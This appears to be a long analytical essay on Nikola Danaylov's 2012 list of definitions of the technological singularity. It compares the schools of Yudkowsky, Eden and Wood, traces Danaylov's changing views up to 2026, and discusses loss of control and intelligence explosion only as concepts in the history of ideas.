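To show the conflict, Yudkowsky imagines someone who makes predictions about 2099 by assuming that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, continues after smarter-than-human AI arrives. He doesn't name Kurzweil here, though Danaylov does, and the example fits Kurzweil well. He predicted that by the end of the century the nonbiological part of human intelligence would be "trillions of trillions of times" more powerful than unaided human intelligence. At one doubling a year, growth by a factor of a trillion trillion takes about eighty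 years, most of them after the late 2020s, when Kurzweil expected computers to pass for human in conversation.

The forecast conflicts with the bolder event horizon claim because the forecaster is trying to outguess minds far better than his own. It also conflicts with the bolder intelligence explosion claim, because annual doubling is the pace of human engineers, and machines that designed their own successors would work much faster. Kurzweil himself supports this second point in the same chapter, where he imagines scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster than today's making a century of progress in an hour. He does allow the growth rate to rise, but along a smooth curve extended from the past.

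The second conflict is harder to avoid than the first. A beginner who can't predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win, so "absolutely unpredictable" is too strong. A rough forecast of computing power might likewise still hold after superhuman minds arrive. Yudkowsky's example does not cover the conflict between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, which arises because anyone who predicts that intelligence will surge until it reaches physical limits is predicting what lies beyond the horizon.

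Unlike Yudkowsky, Danaylov places Vinge "equally" in the event horizon and intelligence explosion schools. The 1983 *Omni* passage that Danaylov quotes supports Yudkowsky's reading, since it is about impenetrability and doesn't mention self-improvement. Danaylov's reading fits Vinge's 1993 essay, which covers impenetrability and also argues that superhuman minds would create still greater ones.

Yudkowsky also requires a school to have an argument with premises and a conclusion, not just a definition. He rejects an older definition of the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, because it gives no reason to find that moment interesting. None of the one-sentence definitions by Kelly, James Martin and Sean Arnott on Danaylov's list meets this standard.

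### Anissimov, Smart, Martin and Arnott

In the thirteenth entry, Michael Anissimov objects that the word "Singularity" has come to mean too much. He says the original definition was about "greater-than-human intelligence accelerating progress", and he excludes life extension, nanotechnology in general and "human-driven progress". Kurzweil, by contrast, had promised that people would live as long as they wanted.

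Danaylov places Anissimov in both the intelligence explosion and accelerating change schools, in contrast to Yudkowsky. The word "accelerating" probably misled Danaylov. The accelerating change school is largely about the acceleration that people already produce, which Anissimov excludes. Futurismic's blog post *The three schools of Singularitarianism* reports that Anissimov felt closer to the other two schools. It quotes him as saying it "doesn't matter" whether technology is speeding up or slowing down, because superintelligence would have a huge impact either way. Kurzweil's 2005 book also quotes Anissimov describing an intelligence explosion followed by an event horizon. He expected "a fundamental discontinuity", which he could not begin to predict, once a transhuman intelligence started to improve itself.

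John Smart has the most elaborate definition. He predicts that technological change will go through a permanent "phase change" some 20 to 140 years from now, depending on which expert one believes. Technology will then develop itself without people, exceed the human mind in complexity, or improve itself so fast that it seems instantaneous to people. He adds that only one of these may happen at first, with the others soon after.

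Those conditions are quite different from one another. A chip industry that ran and redesigned itself without human help might meet the first without being generally intelligent. The definition picks out a single event only if the other changes follow soon, and Smart gives no argument in the quoted passage that they will. He is also the only person on the list who mentions the event horizon to reject it. He says some people expect later events to be "future-incomprehensible", but he disagrees.

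James Martin defines the singularity as "a break in human evolution" caused by the "staggering speed of technological evolution". Danaylov gives no source, and none has turned up. The wording resembles the theme of Martin's 2006 book *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, which BookBrowse summarizes as a turning point that humanity reaches "at breakneck speed", but Martin may equally have said it in his 2011 interview with Danaylov. His definition doesn't require superhuman machines, and the break need not put events beyond human control. Singularity Weblog titled the interview "We Can Control Accelerating Technology".

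Sean Arnott's entry also lacks a source, and Danaylov does not say who Arnott is. Arnott defines the singularity as the point when our creations understand us better than we understand them, "rendering us obsolete". The idea is original, but creations could reach that point without making people obsolete. A shop's recommendation software may predict its customers better than they understand the software, and the customers are not obsolete. Arnott's condition could even be met because machines become harder to understand, while their understanding of people stays the same.

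### The order of the list

Danaylov's "rough chronological order" is exact for the first twelve entries if each person is placed by the earliest text Danaylov uses. This includes Kelly's undated sentence, which is correctly placed between 2005 and 2007. After Yudkowsky, the order is impossible to confirm. Danaylov dates the start of Anissimov's blog to 2006, so the post in entry 13 could be older than Yudkowsky's essay. Smart's passage circulated in more than one version, including a reworded one in Nanotechnology Now's *Singularity*, and Kurzweil was already citing an "extensive series of writings" by Smart in 2005. Some form of the passage may be older than several entries above it.

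The chronological order shows who came first, but it mixes different kinds of statement. Yudkowsky's schools could have helped to sort the eleven entries that come before them. The table below uses these schools to classify the passages Danaylov quotes, which are sometimes narrower than the writers' full views.

| Entry | Date | Uses "singularity"? | Closest school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Thornton | 1847 | No | Intelligence explosion and event horizon, in embryo |
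| 2. Butler | 1863, 1872 | No | Accelerating change |
| 3. Turing | 1951 | No | None |
| 4. Von Neumann | 1958 (Ulam's account) | Yes | Accelerating change |
| 5. Good | 1965 | No | Intelligence explosion |
| 6. Vinge | 1983, 1993 | Yes | Event horizon |
| 7. Moravec | 1988, 1993 | No | Accelerating change |
| 8. Kaczynski | 1995 | No | None |
| 9. Bostrom | 1997 | No | None |
| 10. Kurzweil | 2005 | Only in Danaylov's lead-in | Accelerating change |
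| 11. Kelly | 2006 | Only in Danaylov's lead-in | Accelerating change |
| 12. Yudkowsky | 2007 | Classification | Classification |
| 13. Anissimov | 2006 or later | Yes | Intelligence explosion |
| 14. Smart | Unknown | Yes | Accelerating change and intelligence explosion |
| 15. Martin | Unknown | Only in Danaylov's lead-in | Accelerating change |
| 16. Arnott | Unknown | Yes | None |

Seven passages do not use the word "singularity", although Kurzweil and Kelly use it in their originals just before the words Danaylov quotes. Some of the placements are debatable, especially Butler's and von Neumann's, but accelerating change is clearly the most common school on the list. It is also the one school that plays no part in the definition Danaylov chooses.

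### Loss of control as a missing theme

Turing, Kaczynski and Arnott do not fit Yudkowsky's schools well, and Butler fits only because he compares rates of change. All four are concerned with what happens to people. Butler expects machines to replace them, Turing expects machines to take control, Kaczynski describes people who can no longer do without their machines, and Arnott thinks people will become obsolete. The schools deal with how fast change comes, what drives it and whether anyone can predict it, but they leave open who will be in charge afterwards.

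Whether people keep control is a separate question because the answer can vary within each school. Kurzweil expects accelerating change to give people "power over our fates", while Butler expects it to end in their replacement. In Good's intelligence explosion, the outcome depends on whether the machine is docile. In Kaczynski's scenario, people lose control without any explosion or sudden break.

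This could justify a fourth school, but only Kaczynski's passage clearly meets Yudkowsky's standard, because it draws a conclusion from premises (society grows more complex, and machines make better decisions). The four writers also disagree about the mechanism, so "loss of control or relevance" works better as a second label for entries in any school or in none. The label would also explain why warnings appear on a list of definitions.

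### Danaylov's preference and his remark on ignorance

After the sixteen entries, Danaylov says he tends to favour "the original Vingean definition, as inspired by I.J. Good's intelligence explosion", because it combines self-improving superintelligence with an event-horizon discontinuity. The combination comes from Vinge's 1993 essay rather than the 1983 passage, so "original" is not quite right. But the choice is sensible. The definition identifies the cause of the break and explains why people cannot see past it, whereas Kurzweil's and Martin's definitions don't specify how fast change must be to qualify. In brackets, Danaylov adds the looser working definition he had been using since 2010.

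Danaylov's conclusion is much more sceptical. He thinks that so many definitions make it obvious that nobody really knows what the singularity "is (or will be)", and that the term therefore serves only to "show (or hide) our own ignorance". He closes by asking readers for their own favourite definition, as he had already done in the seventeenth entry.

The conclusion does not follow from the variety of definitions. Suppose two people know everything that will happen in the next century, including the year in which a machine first outperforms all human scientists and the year in which progress becomes too fast to follow. If one calls the first year the singularity and the other calls the second year the singularity, they disagree only about the word. Everyone could also adopt Good's account without learning whether an intelligence explosion will occur. A speaker in Gizmodo's *Is it time to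 give up on the singularity* complains that people use the same word to "mean very different things", which leaves it unclear what anyone is talking about. That is a good reason to define terms, but it is not evidence about what will happen.

Danaylov could have made a better case from Yudkowsky's bolder claims. They are forecasts as well as definitions, and they conflict, so they can't all be true. If informed people hold them confidently and nobody can show which are false, then people are ignorant about the event itself, whatever they call it. Smart's dispute with those who expect an incomprehensible future is a disagreement about forecasts, as is Kelly's doubt that people could build a mind smarter than their own.

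Vinge's definition, which Danaylov prefers, also provides a reply. Unpredictability is part of what Vinge means by "singularity", so someone who says that nobody knows what will follow superhuman intelligence is stating his position, not exposing a gap in it. Vinge can say what the event is, namely the creation of superhuman intelligence and the runaway progress that follows, and he can list four ways it might come about. He thinks people cannot know how the world will go after that. Danaylov's "is (or will be)" treats these as a single question, but on Vinge's definition people can know what the singularity is without knowing what it will be like.

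"Hide" is a fairer charge than "show", at least against some uses of the word "Singularity". The same speaker in the Gizmodo dialogue describes people who expect the Singularity to take care of their health or of climate change. They treat it as a solution, but on Vinge's definition they have no grounds for doing so, because they cannot predict its results.

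## Use of the article and later definitions, 2012 to 2026

Few later writers seem to have used Danaylov's list, and there is no good evidence that people shared it widely. The clearest reuse of his article is *Panel on The Technological Singularity*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, published on 13 March 2013. It is named after a panel discussion with Vinge, the novelist David Brin and two others, but its text is a long quotation from Danaylov's introduction, credited to "Socrates". The quotation covers the five Wiktionary meanings of "singularity" and stops just before the list of definitions of the technological singularity.

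Other writers quote different works by Danaylov. An essay on Integral World, a forum about the philosopher Ken Wilber, quotes a remark about Samuel Butler from Danaylov's earlier website, Singularity Symposium. Mind Matters (2021), a site for news and comment on AI, quotes "The AI Story", a chapter on his blog in which he sees no reason why AI should stop at the human level. Mind Matters objects that he expects too much of AI. Neither piece discusses his definitions.

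Like Danaylov, the AI researcher Zeki Doruk Erden writes in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) that the technological singularity has many definitions, but he cites a 2013 survey by Anders Sandberg, "An overview of models of technological singularity". His conclusion is nearly the opposite of Danaylov's, because he thinks many of the definitions are compatible and mostly stress different aspects of similar things. He sets aside economic and sociological accounts such as Hanson's, and takes the rest to describe a period in which major breakthroughs come so quickly that they change the human condition within a lifetime. This reading is reasonable for the core claims of Yudkowsky's three schools, but it leaves out their bolder claims, which conflict.

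### An argument for changing the meaning

The closest thing to a reply on Danaylov's own blog is *Singularity Defined and Refined* (Singularity Utopia, 2013), posted on 29 October. The essay does not mention the list, which appears only as a related link under the text. Singularity Utopia wrote it in response to a social media post about the word "egregious", which once meant outstanding and now means outstandingly bad. The essay argues that if ordinary words can change this much, nobody has the authority to fix the meaning of "Singularity". It was partly a response to Anissimov, who wanted people to keep to the "original documents".

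Singularity Utopia then proposes a new definition, a limitless intelligence explosion that creates utopia. The essay argues that intelligence produces technology and technology removes scarcity, so an intelligence explosion would end every kind of scarcity, including the shortage of years in a human life. It rejects the event horizon, which was half of Danaylov's preferred definition, arguing that greater intelligence should make the world easier for everyone to understand. It suggests that a better image would be a naked singularity, a hypothetical object in physics with no event horizon to hide it.

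Words do change, but this change is a poor one because it makes utopia part of the meaning. An intelligence explosion that killed everyone would then not count as a singularity, and "the singularity will be good" would be true by definition. People would still want to know whether an intelligence explosion would end well, and they would need another word to ask that. The argument against the event horizon also has a gap, because a superhuman mind could understand far more than people do without becoming any easier for them to understand.

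The essay's criticism of Singularity University is more convincing. The university used the word for "dramatic technological change", which might include the iPhone. But this criticism fits poorly with the claim that all meanings should be open to revision, because it relies on the idea that some revisions make a word less useful. That idea is also the objection to making utopia part of the word's meaning.

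### Definitions sorted by content

One response to the many definitions is to adopt the most demanding one. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. The argument for the strong version is that a curve heading to infinity passes every possible threshold, so nobody could mistake a lesser event for a singularity. This works for definitions that set a level of machine intelligence, but it doesn't settle whether people could follow what was happening or would keep control. And if physics rules out infinite intelligence, as Chalmers and Hutter expect, no event could ever meet the strong definition.

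Amnon Eden, of the London think tank Sapience Project, looked instead for what the definitions have in common. By 2009 he found it unclear what critics of the singularity were actually attacking. Accounts disagreed about whether the superior minds would be machines or enhanced people, whether the singularity was an event or a period, and whether there had been others before. Eden helped to organise conference sessions in Barcelona and Munich, and then co-edited *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), a book in which a critic's short rebuttal follows each essay. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three elements:

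- Superintelligence, meaning minds so far beyond people that measures such as IQ no longer tell us anything.
- Acceleration, meaning faster and faster growth in some quantity. For Good the quantity is intelligence, for Kurzweil it is the computing power a dollar buys, and for Hanson it is economic output.
- Discontinuity, meaning a turning point in history that people cannot see past. It might take hours or decades.

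Eden's elements can show which part of the idea two writers disagree about, which a chronological list can't. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but denies that there will be a discontinuity. He thinks the step to superintelligence need not be more important, on the scale of the cosmos, than earlier steps towards complexity. Readers can also use the elements to sort several of the passages Danaylov quotes.

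| Passage on Danaylov's list | Superintelligence | Acceleration | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann (Ulam's account) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Good | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| Vinge, 1983 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bostrom | Yes | No | No |
| Kurzweil | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anissimov | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smart | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Martin | No | Yes | Yes |

Only Smart's passage clearly has all three elements. The elements missing from Vinge's and Kurzweil's passages appear in their longer works, but Ulam's sentence about von Neumann never mentions superintelligence, even though Eden calls it canonical. Eden's three elements are more useful as a checklist than as a shared definition. "Discontinuity" also combines two ideas, an abrupt change and a future nobody can foresee. Smart expects the abrupt change but denies that what follows must be incomprehensible.

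Eden adds that the word covers two very different scenarios. In one, machines become superintelligent, which he treats as a grave threat. In the other, people become superintelligent by merging with technology, and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. The distinction is useful, but pairing machines with disaster and enhanced people with utopia is too simple. Eden himself warns that a superintelligence, whether artificial or posthuman, might care as little about people as builders care about an anthill. He leaves control out of the definition and treats it as an open question, so neither scenario covers Kaczynski's gradual slide into dependence.

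David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, gives a tighter definition in his 2022 book *The Singularity Principles*. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* sets it out as an unprecedented break in human history that is triggered by AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans", lasts perhaps a decade at most, and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. Wood thus separates the break from the unpredictability, which Eden had combined, and replaces acceleration with a time limit. He also explains why an unpredictable event can still be urgent. If a terrorist wires a nuclear bomb to a random trigger, nobody can say when it will explode, but everyone knows the result will be devastating.

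Wood sorts rival usages by what they expect to change. Singularity University uses the word for upheavals in single industries, such as the switch from film to digital photography. Kurzweil expects all of human life to change. Turing expects people to lose their place as the most intelligent species, so that their fate would depend on machines as the fate of gorillas now depends on people. Vinge uses the word for a future that nobody can foresee. Turing's view fits naturally into this scheme but not into Yudkowsky's schools. In Transpolitica, Wood also rejects a popular alternative, the moment when an AI becomes "self-aware", because the phrase conflates a system's ability to inspect and improve its own code with conscious feelings, and the first could speed up progress without the second.

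He also found an early use of the word that is missing from Danaylov's list. In 1873, 85 years before Ulam's tribute, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points" at which causes too small to notice have enormous effects. One of his examples is a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside. Maxwell's idea only partly resembles Vinge's. For Maxwell, prediction fails because the causes are too small to measure, while for Vinge it fails because the minds involved are too clever to follow.

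Wood's definition is also inconsistent. He endorses Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence and says his definition "dovetails" with them, but only AIs can trigger his Singularity. If brain implants made people superhuman first, that would count as a singularity under Vinge's definition but not Wood's. The shorter version in a notice by Di Berardo (2022), likewise titled *The Singularity Principles*, is narrower in another way. It begins with the emergence of artificial general intelligence, which need not be far beyond the human level.

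Neither scheme is chronological. Wood discusses Kurzweil's 2005 book before Turing's 1951 talk, and Eden's elements have no dates. Danaylov's chronology is more useful for working out who could have influenced whom.

### Danaylov's later views

In October 2022 Danaylov interviewed Wood. In *David Wood on the Singularity Principles* (2022), he included a shorter definition by Wood among his favourite quotations: the profound change in the human condition that greater-than-human intelligence would trigger. This definition has the same cause as Vinge's, but it omits self-improvement and the event horizon, the features for which Danaylov had preferred Vinge's definition in 2012. However, liking a quotation is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

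Danaylov's attitude to the subject had changed by May 2024. In *Transhumanist Manifestos and Dilemmas* (2024), he recalled that about fifteen years earlier he had asked whether technology would replace biology, and had feared that immortality might require too great a sacrifice. Within months he decided he knew the answer, and wrote a manifesto urging people to break the "chains of biology and death". He now considered manifestos naïve and often dangerous, and said he had gone back to doubt. The essay doesn't define the singularity. Danaylov last modified the 2012 article six weeks later, and left his preference for Vinge's definition in place.

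Three essays from June 2025 return to people on the list. *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2025) reuses part of the old entry and adds Butler's call to destroy every machine, which the entry had left out. Danaylov still takes the satire at face value and describes Butler as a Luddite who wrote "with conviction". Five days later, in *Did the Unabomber See the Singularity Coming?* (2025), he quoted Kaczynski's prediction that society's decisions will become too complex for people to make, and commented, "In other words: the Singularity." That comment is wrong by the definition he preferred in 2012, because Kaczynski's scenario doesn't require superhuman machines.

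The essay on von Neumann is the least careful of the three. In 2012 Danaylov had called the sentence about "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated" progress von Neumann's "alleged" definition. Socrates (2025), in *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity*, calls it von Neumann's "own working definition", but again gives no source and doesn't explain why he dropped "alleged". He also calls von Neumann the "true origin point" of thinking about the singularity and says that his idea concerned the end of predictability more than smarter machines. So within about two weeks Danaylov had used "singularity" for a growing dependence on machines and for progress too fast to understand. Neither use required the self-improving superintelligence that he had once thought crucial.

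By July 2026 Danaylov was more interested in how the idea affects the people who believe it. In *The Singularity Is a Story, Not a Prison*, Danaylov (2026) calls Kurzweil's account of cosmic history, which ends with the universe waking up, "creationism in scientific clothing" because it promises immortality and abundance, as religions do, and gives humanity a special role. He similarly criticizes Silicon Valley's claim that technological progress is unstoppable. Danaylov, who grew up in communist Bulgaria, points out that much the same technology served socialism, fascism and democracy. He concludes that what people do with technology is a political choice, and that calling one outcome inevitable tells them they have no say in it.

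In the interview behind that post, Philosophy Portal's *The Technological Singularity as Story*, Danaylov says that he was a "total singularity fan" for four or five years, until the science fiction writer Karl Schroeder told him, probably around 2012, to treat the singularity as one camera lens among several. Each lens brings out something different and distorts something else. In an earlier post on Singularity Weblog, Danaylov had argued that a "multiplicity" would be ethically better and safer than a singularity. That argument plays on the everyday sense of "singular", the first of his five dictionary meanings. A world with many superintelligent machines and many ways of life could still have gone through Vinge's singularity.

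One of Danaylov's examples in the Philosophy Portal interview counts against his 2012 conclusion. He admires the historian Ada Palmer's work on the Renaissance, and says that political scientists identify the period with the first republics, economists with banking, and others with new art or science. They even date it to different centuries. These definitions differ because scholars care about different things, not because nobody knows what happened, since historians know a great deal about the period. Danaylov does not apply this to the singularity, where ignorance about the future is real.

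Danaylov has not withdrawn his preference for Vinge's definition, but he no longer seems to use it. Nothing he said in 2026 contradicts it, since someone can reject Kurzweil's single path and still think that self-improving machines would bring a break nobody can see past. But the 2026 interview contains no definition of the singularity, and in it Danaylov calls the future open because people have yet to choose, whereas Vinge thought it was open because people could not foresee what superhuman minds would do.

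### Testing the definition he preferred

The easiest part of Danaylov's preferred definition to test against evidence is the idea, taken from Good, that machines help design better machines. Erden sees no path from present AI to this, because neural networks lose old knowledge when they learn something new and are unlikely to define useful subgoals for themselves. The first objection does not apply to a model that helps researchers build its successor, since it can do that without learning anything itself, and the second matters less while people still choose the goals.

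To show that an intelligence explosion had begun, researchers would need to see each new generation of models speed up AI research further, since a single speed-up could be a one-time step to a faster but steady rate. Even repeated speed-ups would not test the event horizon, the idea that people could not understand a world with superhuman minds in it, because they measure only the pace of research.
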